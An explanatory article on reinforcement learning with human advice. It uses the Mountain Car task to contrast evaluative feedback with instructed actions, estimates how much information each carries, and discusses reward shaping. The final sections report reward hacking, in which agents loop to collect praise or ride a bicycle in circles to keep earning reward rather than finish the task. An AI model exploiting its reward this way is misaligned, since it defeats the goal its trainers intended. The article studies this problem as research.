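# Evaluative advice in reinforcement learning from human feedback: rewarding an agent's actions, compared with telling it what to do

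## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where a human can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings (the environment) change, and the agent receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the reward, but a person can also take part while the agent is learning, either by judging what it has just done (evaluative advice) or by telling it what to do (informative advice). Researchers have used such human help to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

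The idea of teaching a machine by talking to it is old. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to teach a machine roughly as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a system that could learn by being told. Reinforcement learning makes the idea concrete by specifying the exact calculations the learner performs when it receives a signal.

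### Mountain Car

Mountain Car, a small standard test problem, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Gravity is stronger than the car's engine, so driving straight at the goal fails. The car has to rock back and forth, gaining speed with each swing, until it has enough to get over the top.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) used this task to study how people teach. In the paper's version, the agent observes the car's position $p$ (from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor at −0.53) and its velocity $v$ (from −0.07 to 0.07, positive meaning rightwards) at each step. It can then accelerate left, accelerate right, or leave the engine off. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and nothing for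 reaching the goal, so it gets the highest total reward by reaching the goal in the fewest steps.

The task has a known best rule, and a short one. Accelerate in the direction of travel, and if the car is standing still, pick a side at random:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} +1 \text{ (right)} & v > 0 \\ -1 \text{ (left)} & v < 0 \\ \text{either, at random} & v = 0 \end{cases}$$

That is a large part of why Bignold and colleagues chose this task. An experimenter who knows the right action in every situation can mark each piece of human advice as correct or incorrect, which is impossible in most tasks where people would want the help. The task can also mislead human judges, because the right action is often to drive away from the goal. Someone who grades the car on whether it is getting closer to the top of the right-hand hill will mark good moves as bad.

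### States, actions and values

The state is the situation in which the agent has to act, here $s = (p, v)$. Bignold and colleagues divide the ranges of $p$ and $v$ into twenty bins each, which makes 400 states. The car can never reach some of these states. For example, it cannot be at the top of the left hill and already moving fast to the right. An action is one of the things the agent can do, $a \in \{\text{left}, \text{none}, \text{right}\}$. A state and the action the agent takes in it form a state-action pair, $(s, a)$, and this small problem has 1,200 of them.

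A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In general it is a table of probabilities, one for each action in each state:

$$\pi(s,a) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$$

The best rule for Mountain Car is also a policy. It puts all the probability on one action whenever the car is moving.

The reward is the number that comes back after a step, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. Where the task itself defines it, as with the −1 per step, it is the environment reward, as opposed to any number a person might add. The agent's aim is to make the sum of its rewards large over the long run, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count in that sum:

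$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the discount factor with a corridor of three squares that has a reward of 1 at one end. At $\gamma = 0$, only the final move into the goal has any value, because the agent ignores rewards beyond the next step. At $\gamma = 1$, the agent in the middle square has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can eventually reach the goal both ways. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prefers the shorter route.

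Bignold and colleagues' version of Mountain Car also uses $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the discounted totals of long drives nearly equal. A car with $n$ penalised steps still to go has a discounted total of $-10(1 - 0.9^n)$. This is about −6.5 for ten steps, −9.95 for fifty and −10.00 for a hundred. The environment reward therefore favours a drive of fifty steps over one of a hundred by only about 0.05, and an agent that learns from this reward alone needs a lot of experience.

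The action value, or $Q$, is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

An agent that knew the $Q$ of the best policy would only need to take the action with the highest value in each state.

The advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action, then

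$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

In Mountain Car every action value before the goal is negative, so a value of −8 looks bad on its own. Suppose the three actions in some state have values −8, −9 and −9, and the agent picks each a third of the time. The average is −8.67, so the advantages are +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. If the agent then learns to pick the first action every time, and the values stay the same, the average rises to −8 and the first action's advantage falls to zero. An action's advantage can therefore change as the agent improves even when its value does not, so it matters which of the two a person means by calling an action "good".

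### How the agent learns

At the start the agent does not know $Q$ and has to estimate it. Q-learning, the method that drives the car of Bignold and colleagues, keeps a table with one estimate for each state-action pair and corrects one entry after every step. Najar and Chetouani give the correction as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

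The bracket is the difference between the entry already in the table and a newer estimate of the same value, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that difference that the update closes. To pick its next action, the agent usually takes the one with the highest entry for its current state, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks at random, so that it keeps trying different actions. Bignold and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 0.25, deliberately low, so that the car would learn slowly by itself and the person's contribution would matter.

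The car has little to go on early in training. Suppose the whole table starts at zero. After the first step, the entry for that state-action pair becomes $0 + 0.25\,(-1 + 0 - 0) = -0.25$. If the car comes back and makes the same move, and the next state still has an untried action at zero, the entry drops to about −0.44. The updates are the same after a good move and a bad one, because the environment reward is −1 in both cases. The table first gains information about which moves lead out of the valley when the car reaches the goal, more or less by luck. That information then spreads backwards one entry at a time as the car passes through those states again.

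A policy-gradient method works without such a table. Its policy is a formula with adjustable parameters. After the agent plays out an episode, the update shifts the parameters to change the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Many versions use the advantage instead of the raw return, so that actions that turned out better than usual become more likely and the rest less likely.

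### One pass through the loop

Suppose the car is rolling left up the left-hand slope and the table is still nearly empty. It should keep accelerating left under the best rule.

The agent looks up its three entries and is about to accelerate right. This is the earliest point at which a person can step in. She can say "left", and the agent takes that action instead. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, a suggestion works this way and applies only to the step at which the person gives it. The agent gets the experience of a good move, which should bring it to the goal sooner. But the environment still returns −1, so the entry for "left" goes down just as it would if the agent had chosen the move itself, and the table contains no record of the advice. A person can also step in at this point only to forbid an action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi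 and colleagues, 2019) describes work in which a human overseer blocked catastrophic actions during training, and the blocked state-action pairs were then used to train a classifier that could detect and block such actions itself.

If the car accelerates right without being told what to do, loses speed and receives a reward of −1, the person can still change that reward. In the same experiment, approval adds 1 and disapproval subtracts 1, so a disapproving trainer turns the −1 into −2. With a learning rate of 0.25, this lowers the entry for "right" by 0.25 more than silence would have. That is about five times the difference between the fifty-step and the hundred-step drive, so a single keypress has a large effect compared with the environment's own reward. The effect can also spread to neighbouring states on later passes, because the update for the previous state uses the best entry of this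 one.

The weakness of intervening through the reward is that it comes after the action. *The Actor-Advisor*, a 2019 paper on combining outside advice with a policy-gradient learner, notes that a teacher who can only give rewards can only object to an unwanted action, whereas advice on the choice itself can stop or redirect the agent before it acts. This difference matters for a robot near a staircase, though hardly for a simulated car.

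The third place a person can step in is the policy itself. The designer can let the person's input directly raise the probability of "left" in this state, for this visit and later ones. The effect lasts longer than a one-off override and does not work through a reward. However, changing the policy directly does not solve the timing problem if the person's input consists of judgements given after the fact. *The Actor-Advisor* also notes that a policy built up slowly from critique does not prevent early mistakes.

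Najar and Chetouani add one more place, between the reward and the policy, where a designer can write the person's evaluation directly into the action values. They also reserve the term "policy shaping" for changes to the policy and call the one-off override "decision biasing", while Bignold and colleagues use "policy shaping" for the override too. Whichever terms are used, the same human message can go in at several of these points. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have built algorithms that treat a simple "good" as a label for the right action, as a reward, or as an advantage. The designer chooses among these readings, not the person who presses the key, and may guess wrong about what that person meant.

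### Two meanings of "reinforcement learning from human feedback"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the broad sense, is any reinforcement learning in which the agent learns from signals people give it, whether approval, corrections, suggested actions or comparisons.

In the narrow sense, reinforcement learning from human feedback is the method that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would favour. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers now use this method as one part of a longer process, which also includes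 reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The recipe relies on comparisons because people are bad at the alternative. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, an evaluator cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two responses is better. To get from such choices back to a number, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

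$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\right)}$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two outputs, or two stretches of behaviour, and $R$ is the total reward that the model assigns to each. If the first output's reward is one point higher, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $R$ until these predictions fit the choices people actually made, and $R$ then replaces the missing environment reward.

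A comparison covers a whole output, so it doesn't identify which action led to the preference, but it requires little human feedback. In their 2017 experiments, Paul Christiano and co-workers showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and Zhang and colleagues report that the amount of feedback was as little as 1% of the number of actions the agent took. When a person judges single actions instead, each judgement applies to one state-action pair, but the person has to keep watching.

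It is also older than learning from comparisons. Najar and Chetouani list such work from as early as 1994, while Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to two independent papers from 2011. They date the name RLHF only to the early 2020s. Even Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper people now cite as the founding work of RLHF, called their method preference-based reinforcement learning.

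Kaufmann and colleagues' definition of RLHF falls somewhere between the two senses. They count critique, numerical scores and action advice as possible forms of RLHF, but only where the human feedback defines the agent's goal. If the environment reward already defines the goal and the person merely helps, they call it "assisted" reinforcement learning. By this test, Mountain Car with a human trainer falls outside RLHF, since the −1 per step defines the task with or without the trainer. The distinction is reasonable for a survey of reward models but inconvenient for the study of advice, because a trainer who presses "yes" after a good move gives the same feedback in both settings, and the agent has the same problem of how to interpret it.

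## What evaluative advice and informative advice each tell the agent

A trainer's "yes" conveys very little, and writing the message out in full shows that the agent has to fill in most of it. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, 2024) makes the most explicit attempt to write such messages out, using a compact notation for exchanges between people and AI systems. The paper applies the notation to a music recommender, a sketching robot, a meeting scheduler and the Mountain Car experiment of Bignold and colleagues.

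### The two definitions

In this notation, with the letters made consistent, evaluative advice is:

```
give-evaluative_advice(S, A, R) ≡
    provide(R: feedback.eval, [S: input.state, A: output.action])
    ← select(R), map(S, A, R)
```

The notation has two basic acts, `provide` and `request`. Here the person provides R, which comes first in the brackets. The square brackets hold the state S and the action A that R refers to, which were the agent's input and output. The label `feedback.eval` is R's type. Everything that passes between person and machine in this scheme is an input, an output or feedback, and an evaluation is one kind of feedback.

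The last line describes how the person produces the message. `select(R)` means that she picks R from a set of options; the notation uses `create` for making something new. `map(S, A, R)` means that she attaches her choice to the state-action pair. She contributes only R, since S and A come from the agent's behaviour.

Informative advice looks similar but has a different item in front:

```
give-informative_advice(S, A, B) ≡
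    provide(B: output.action, [S: input.state, A: output.action])
    ← modify(A, B), map(S, B)
```

The person now provides B, and there is no R. B is an action, so it has the same type as the agent's own output. `modify(A, B)` replaces the agent's action with hers, and `map(S, B)` attaches the replacement to the state.

In the preprint by Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, the table of Mountain Car messages mislabels the informative definition as `give-evaluative_advice`, and the published version has the same error. This is plainly a slip, because the definition provides an action and replaces the agent's choice, the message in the neighbouring column has the right name, and an appendix to the published version lists the same kind of replacement as `informative-advice`.

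### One exchange in both forms

Take the earlier case of the car that is rolling left up the left-hand slope and about to accelerate the wrong way, to the right, and put it at position −0.8 with velocity −0.02. The display shows the trainer both the situation and the choice. She can then send either of these:

| Advice | State S | Agent's action A | What the trainer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | (−0.8, −0.02) | right | R = −1 |
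| Informative | (−0.8, −0.02) | right | B = left |

If the agent accelerates right and the trainer responds with −1, the agent can infer that she disapproves of that action in that state, but not whether she wants it to coast or accelerate left. With the same single keypress, she could advise "left" and specify the action she wants.

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust describe the state in this exchange as the car's position alone, which would not be enough for the agent to learn from. At position −0.8, the car should accelerate left on the way up and right on the way down, so a record without the velocity would contain both praise and blame for the same action at the same position.

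Their formal definition of informative advice also includes a requirement that the experiment did not. Strictly, it describes a correction, in which the trainer modifies an action A that the agent has already chosen. The trainers of Bignold and colleagues simply named a direction for the next step, which requires only S and B. The definition also covers a trainer who agrees with the agent, since the accompanying description allows her to leave the action unchanged. B then equals A, so saying "right" when the agent has already chosen "right" amounts to saying "yes".

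*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, distinguishes the two kinds of advice more clearly. In its scheme, the system turns each piece of feedback into a target, which can be a single state-action pair, with a number attached. A person giving evaluative advice supplies the number for a target that comes from the agent's behaviour. If she gives informative advice instead, she supplies the action and the designer assumes the number, which is 1 if she is always right and between 0 and 1 if she is less reliable.

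The trainer's "left" can therefore be written as evaluative advice that assigns a value of 1 to the action left in state (−0.8, −0.02), even though the agent did not take that action. The reverse conversion does not work, because a −1 for "right" doesn't specify which action to take instead, and the agent can infer one only if there is a single alternative.

### What R leaves open

The operation `select` can take a second item, the set of options from which the person selects, but the definition of evaluative advice leaves it out. Najar and Chetouani list the sets researchers have used: any number from −1 to 1, only the two values −1 and +1, the words "correct" and "wrong", and in one case only praise, so that a trainer could object only by withholding it. The same number means different things in different sets. A +1 is full approval if the person has only two buttons, but faint approval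 if they have a slider that goes up to 10. Its weight also depends on the task's own rewards. In Mountain Car a +1 exactly cancels the −1 for the step, but in a game scored in thousands of points it would make hardly any difference.

The definition also leaves out timing. It treats S and A as known to the agent, but a keypress does not identify which pair the trainer meant. Bignold and colleagues gave their trainers half a second per step and attached any evaluation to the action just taken. At a faster pace, the car would have taken several more actions before a person could react, and the designer would have to decide which of them the "no" was about, which is the credit assignment problem. In Metz and colleagues' scheme, a translation step must turn the raw keypress into both a target and a number.

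The biggest gap is what R measures. Suppose the car does accelerate left at −0.8 and the trainer presses +1. An agent could take this in at least three ways:

- R is a reward, one extra point earned at this step. The agent adds it to the environment's −1 and to whatever comes later, and earlier actions that led to this state gain value as well.
- R is an action value, the trainer's estimate of how well things will go from here. She has already taken the later consequences into account, so the agent should not add them again. Najar and Chetouani describe work from the 1990s that got this effect by setting the discount factor to zero.
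- R is a label, "correct". Its size means nothing. Ten presses do not make the action ten times as correct, although they may make the agent surer of it.

The value reading cannot be literally true in Mountain Car, where every action value lies between −10 and 0, so no action can be worth +1. A designer who wants this reading has to treat the number as a preference between actions rather than a quantity on the same scale as $Q$. The type `feedback.eval` is compatible with all three readings. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust call R a reward in their plain-language description, which matches the experiment they were describing, but the rest of the definition does not depend on R being a reward.

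### When the advice comes and what it takes to give it

Najar and Chetouani divide advice given during a task mainly by time, into guidance about future actions and feedback about past ones. An instruction can therefore make the agent try an action for the first time. A trainer who only evaluates has to wait for the agent to try it, and can never approve of accelerating left on that slope if the car never does it.

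Trainers apparently try to get around this limitation. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal, which Najar and Chetouani discuss, people who could only give evaluations also used them to guide future actions. An agent that credits such a signal to its previous action learns the wrong thing. Performance improved significantly once the trainers had a separate channel for guidance. Evaluations do have one advantage over the environment reward here, because the agent can stop exploring in a state once it tries the right action and is told "yes".

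Bignold and colleagues point out that if the adviser rules out the best action in advance, the agent may never try it and so never learn that it was the best.

They also argue that evaluating demands less of a person than instructing. An evaluator only needs to see how an action turned out, whereas an instructor has to know the right action beforehand. For many tasks this is obviously true. Someone who can't cook can still tell that a robot has burnt the toast.

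But the argument is weaker when the evaluation is meant to mark single actions as right or wrong. A trainer can correctly call an action wrong if she knows of one better action, but to correctly call it right, meaning best, she has to know that no other action is better. If she knows that, she could have named the action instead. Mountain Car, where good moves can look bad, is a task of this kind. Bignold and colleagues explained the solution beforehand to all their trainers, including those who would only evaluate.

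Evaluative advice more clearly saves the designer work, because the same two buttons, one for good and one for bad, can be used in any task. With instructions, the designer has to decide which word, key or gesture stands for which action, and the list grows with the agent's abilities. In a study that Bignold and colleagues describe, in which a robot did a cleaning task, people could advise seven different actions through sound and vision.

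An instruction can also cover many states at once, unlike an evaluation of a single action. "Accelerate in the direction you are moving" applies to every state in which the car is moving, and a trainer can give it before the first run. Najar and Chetouani call this general advice. Writing it takes expertise, because the trainer has to foresee the situations and know what the agent can sense. An instruction given in the moment is easier to produce, but the agent has to work out which other states it applies to. If the trainer says "left" when the car is at −0.8, for example, the agent has to work out whether to accelerate left everywhere on that slope or only while the car is rolling left.

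Najar and Chetouani place these forms of teaching on a line from exploration to control. At one end, the agent learns alone from a built-in reward. Evaluations come next, followed by corrections, guidance that narrows the choice to a few actions, and instructions that name one action. Demonstrations, in which the person carries out the task, are at the other end. Input further along the line reveals the best policy more directly.

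### How much information each message carries

Bignold and colleagues count $\log_2 n$ bits of information in a recommended action when there are $n$ possible actions, which makes three bits for eight actions. They count one bit in a yes/no evaluation. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The two answers usually aren't equally likely for an evaluation, so it usually carries less than one bit on average.

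Suppose exactly one of eight actions is right, the agent has no idea which, and the trainer is never wrong. If she names the right action, eight possibilities shrink to one, and the agent gains 3 bits. Now suppose she can only judge, and the agent tries an arbitrary action. One time in eight she says "yes", which settles the matter and is also worth 3 bits. Seven times in eight she says "no", which only strikes one action off the list and is worth $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. On average, the agent gets

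$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} \approx 0.375 + 0.169 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

A yes/no evaluation carries at most one bit, which is the amount Bignold and colleagues count. For an untrained agent with eight actions, an instruction carries about five and a half times as much information as an evaluation, not three times as much.

With only two actions, an evaluation carries as much information as an instruction, 1 bit, because if one action is wrong the other must be right. Bignold and colleagues' task is close to this case. The car has three actions, but coasting is never the best one, and the trainers who gave instructions could only choose between left and right. An agent that knew this could learn as much from being told that going right was wrong as from being told to go left. An agent that thought all three actions were equally likely to be best would get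 1.58 bits from an instruction and 0.92 from an evaluation.

The sums also change as the agent learns. Let $p$ be the probability that its chosen action is right, and suppose that otherwise each of the remaining $n-1$ actions is equally likely to be the right one. The information in each message is then

$$I_{\text{judge}} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$$I_{\text{name}} = I_{\text{judge}} + (1-p)\log_2(n-1)$$

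For eight actions this gives:

| Chance that the agent's choice is right | Judging the choice | Naming the right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 19 in 20 | 0.29 bits | 0.43 bits |

The formula for informative advice contains the formula for evaluative advice, because a trainer who names the right action also reveals whether the agent's own choice was right. If it was wrong, the agent also learns which action to take instead. This extra information is valuable early on but adds very little once the agent rarely makes mistakes. Evaluations provide the most information in between, when the agent is right about half the time.

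An agent can also identify the right action from several evaluations instead of one instruction. If it never repeats a rejected action, it needs 4.4 evaluations on average to find the right one of eight. It has to return to the same state for each new attempt, though, and Mountain Car has hundreds of states.

This calculation measures only the information about which action is best. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, some of which an instruction does not contain. An agent told "left" does not learn whether accelerating right would have lost it a second or wrecked the car. The calculation also assumes that only one action is right. When several are equally good, saying "yes" to one or naming one does not rule out the others.

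### Cases near the boundary

Suppose the car has just accelerated right and the trainer says "no, left". Najar and Chetouani group this correction with evaluations because it comes after the action. Metz and colleagues group it with instructions because the trainer has to think of an action the agent didn't take. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) treats both evaluations and corrections as assessments of the agent's action, but adds that a correction also provides information about potentially correct actions. Naming the right action does also tell the agent whether the one it took was right.

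It makes more sense to count a correction as informative advice, since the trainer supplies an action. But the advice arrives late, so the agent has to be programmed to apply a correction such as "left" to the state it was in a moment ago rather than its current state.

A correction may also be weaker than it sounds. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a stretch of behaviour $\xi$ such that

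$$\xi + \Delta\xi \succ \xi$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". The corrected behaviour only has to be better than the original, not the best possible. Under this definition "left" means that left beats right, and coasting might beat both. What remains is a comparison for which the person has come up with one of the options.

In an ordinary comparison, the system supplies two options and the person only ranks them. Najar and Chetouani and Metz and colleagues agree that this is evaluative advice, although the person gives no number and both options may be terrible. With eight possible actions, a comparison is weak evidence about which is best. If the two options are chosen arbitrarily, the best action is missing from the pair six times in eight, and the answer is then no more useful for finding it than a coin toss. If the ranking of the other actions is random, a comparison carries 0.25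 bits about which action is best, less than half as much as a yes/no evaluation. If there are only two actions in total, ranking them identifies the best one.

Whether "Don't do that" is informative or evaluative depends on when it is said. Bignold and colleagues count advice about actions to avoid as informative, which fits these words before the agent acts, but afterwards they are a negative evaluation. They rule out the same action either way, though the earlier advice spares the agent the mistake. A standing ban, such as an owner forbidding a household robot to cross the carpet with a wet mop, covers situations that may not have come up yet. Metz and colleagues put rules and constraints of this kind in a separate category, descriptive feedback, so their scheme does not treat everything a person might say as either evaluation or instruction.

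An agent should learn two things from an undo command, each about a different state. Suppose a robot has put a cup on the wrong shelf and its owner says "undo". For the present state, this is an instruction to pick the cup up again. For the previous state, it is an evaluation that putting the cup there was wrong, but the owner has not indicated where it should go. Metz and colleagues note that a system can record whether a person intervened as a binary value. That keeps the evaluation but loses the instruction. This distinction hardly applies in Mountain Car, because no single action restores the car's previous position and speed.

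Silence fits neither definition, because the person supplies neither an R nor a B. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, the agent carried on as if it had no trainer. Metz and colleagues point out that silence may be a form of agreement, and that this affects how to interpret the feedback people do give. If a chat assistant has optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a click probably reflects a stronger reaction than an answer to a direct question does.

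The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on what she could have done. If the agent shows its next move and she has time to replace it, her silence is close to a "yes". If she had only half a second, she may have been too slow. Recording silence as R = 0 doesn't remove this ambiguity, since silence suggests disapproval from a trainer who usually praises and approval from one who usually scolds. Some methods therefore estimate what a particular trainer's silence means.

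### What the person gives and how the agent uses it

None of these distinctions settles what the agent should do with the advice. Bignold and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They describe evaluative and informative advice as "also known as reward-shaping and policy-shaping respectively", as if each kind of message came with its own method of learning. Yet in the same paper they explain that the first pair of terms is about how a person instructs the agent and the second about how the agent incorporates what she gives. The explanation is right and the equation is wrong. The two choices are independent, and all four combinations exist:

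| | Agent uses it through the reward | Agent uses it on the policy or the choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives an evaluation ("good") | The agent adds +1 to the reward for accelerating left | The agent raises its probability of accelerating left in this state |
| Person gives an instruction ("left") | The agent gives itself a bonus for accelerating left | The agent accelerates left, or raises its probability of doing so in this state |

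The Mountain Car trainers used the methods in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Najar and Chetouani give examples of the other two. In a 1992 system, Clouse and Utgoff turned instructions into rewards by reinforcing the actions that the teacher proposed. Several more recent methods use evaluations to adjust the policy directly, without treating them as rewards.

The cells are broad. An instruction does not have to replace the agent's choice completely, for example. Where actions are quantities, such as how hard to push, a robot can blend its own choice $a^E$ with the supervisor's $a^S$:

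$$a = k\,a^E + (1-k)\,a^S$$

With $k = 0.25$, a robot that was going to push with a force of 4 and is told "8" pushes with a force of 7. Evaluations do not fit every use in the right-hand column. Najar and Chetouani list no method that uses them for a one-off override, which makes sense because a judgement of the previous action cannot by itself override the next one.

Confusing the content of advice with how the agent uses it has led to at least one misclassification. Bignold and colleagues describe the Advise algorithm as using recommended actions, while Najar and Chetouani list it among the methods that use right/wrong evaluations to shape the policy.

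It also makes experiments hard to interpret. If one group of agents receives evaluations that change the reward, and another receives instructions that directly change the choice of action, the groups differ in both the kind of advice and how it is used. If the instructed agents learn faster, the reason may be that "left" contains more information than "bad", or that changing behaviour directly works faster than changing the reward. To find out which, an experimenter would have to vary the kind of advice and its use separately.

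## Adding the human's evaluation to the environment's reward

The simplest thing a designer can do with a trainer's "yes" or "no" is add it to the environment reward as +1 or −1, as in the Mountain Car experiment. This is reward shaping. In its general form, the designer multiplies the evaluation $H$ by a weight $\beta$, which sets how much the trainer's opinion counts against the task's own reward, and the agent learns from the sum:

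$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\,H(s,a)$$

The rest of the learning method stays the same, so any agent that can learn from a reward can learn from this one.

A single update in Mountain Car shows the size of the effect. The learning rate is still 0.25 and the discount factor is still 0.9, with $\beta = 1$. The car has just made a move whose table entry is −4, the environment has given the usual reward of −1, and the best entry in the new state is also −4.

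| Trainer | Reward the agent learns from | Newer estimate of the move's value | New table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6 | −4 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = −4.15 |
| "Yes" | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 | −4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = −3.9 |
| "No" | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 + 0.9 × (−4) = −5.6 | −4 + 0.25 × (−1.6) = −4.4 |

Without advice, the entry falls a little. With praise it rises, and with blame it falls further. If the trainer says "yes" every time the car makes this move, and the next state's entry stays at −4, the move's entry settles at −3.6 instead of −4.6. The entries for moves that lead to this one can also rise by up to 0.9, because the agent counts praise as part of the reward it tries to maximize over the long run.

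### How praise can change the goal

Suppose the car is driving well and the trainer says "yes" after every step. Each +1 cancels the −1 for the step, so the car's total reward is zero whether it reaches the goal in fifty steps or never gets there, and it no longer has any incentive to finish.

With $\beta = 2$, each praised step is worth +1 instead of −1, so the discounted totals of the original task change sign: about 6.5 for ten steps, 9.95 for fifty and 10 for an endless loop. Longer drives now earn more, which gives the agent a reason not to finish.

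A car that never finishes has to make some bad moves that an attentive trainer would object to. If she praises a fraction $p$ of the steps in a loop and blames the rest, the average reward per step is $\beta(2p-1) - 1$. At $\beta = 2$, this is positive only if she praises more than three quarters of the steps, and at $\beta = 1$ it is never positive.

The problem first came up with rewards that programmers had written. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal.

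### Do people really create such loops?

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, called these loops positive circuits. Bignold and colleagues report that Knox and Stone confirmed an earlier finding that trainers prefer rewarding to punishing, which makes such loops more likely. Knox and Stone later reduced the harm with an agent that valued human reward over the long term. Only an agent that values future reward can get caught in a loop, but valuing it does less harm if the agent can still earn human reward after reaching the goal. If the car goes back to the valley after each success and its reward keeps adding up, it no longer loses future reward by finishing.

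In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people create profitable loops. They distinguished two reasons a person might reward a learner. She might be setting incentives, assuming the learner will collect as much reward as it can, or she might be communicating, expecting the learner to take the reward as a sign that its action was right. She should avoid profitable loops if she is setting incentives, but they do no harm if she is communicating.

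The task was to train a cartoon dog to walk across a three-by-three grid of tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right. The dog had to go up the left side and along the top, avoiding the other four tiles, which were a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs, and each dog made one of the 24 possible moves. After each move, they chose a response on a slider that ran from an electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers scored the responses from −1 to +1.

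They then added up the scores for a six-move loop along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. If people had been setting incentives, this total should have been zero or less, but it averaged +1.20. To check that people understood what they were offering, the researchers also asked them which sequences of treatment a dog would like. Of the 39 people, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. According to answers like these, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat.

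Sixteen people rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, which neither hypothesis predicted. A dog could have earned endless praise from them by pacing back and forth. Most of them had mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

A slider that mixes shocks with words might have confused people about what kind of signal they were sending, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used a scale with only physical treatment (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a scale with only words. This made no detectable difference. With the physical scale, 36 of 40 people created a loop, compared with 35 of 40 with the verbal scale.

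Generous early praise would do little harm if trainers withdrew it later, and they do, but slowly. In the next experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to improve, and on the last day it walked the six-move loop. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the loop still earned +0.67 on average, with a positive total from 24 of the 37 people. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for a week before it walked the loop. By then the average had dropped to +0.19, not distinguishable from zero, although people were still rewarding the correct steps along the path.

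In the most telling experiment, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned. Some of the dogs maximised reward, and the others treated each response as evidence about which action was right. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house. The reward-maximising dogs stayed outside and collected praise. Their trainers could have stopped this by rewarding the path less, but they rewarded the intermediate steps as much as the other trainers did. A simulated teacher could train every kind of dog by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden, so the task was possible. Results were similar in two further versions with 180 people each, one using dogs that never explored at random and the other using cartoon children as the learners.

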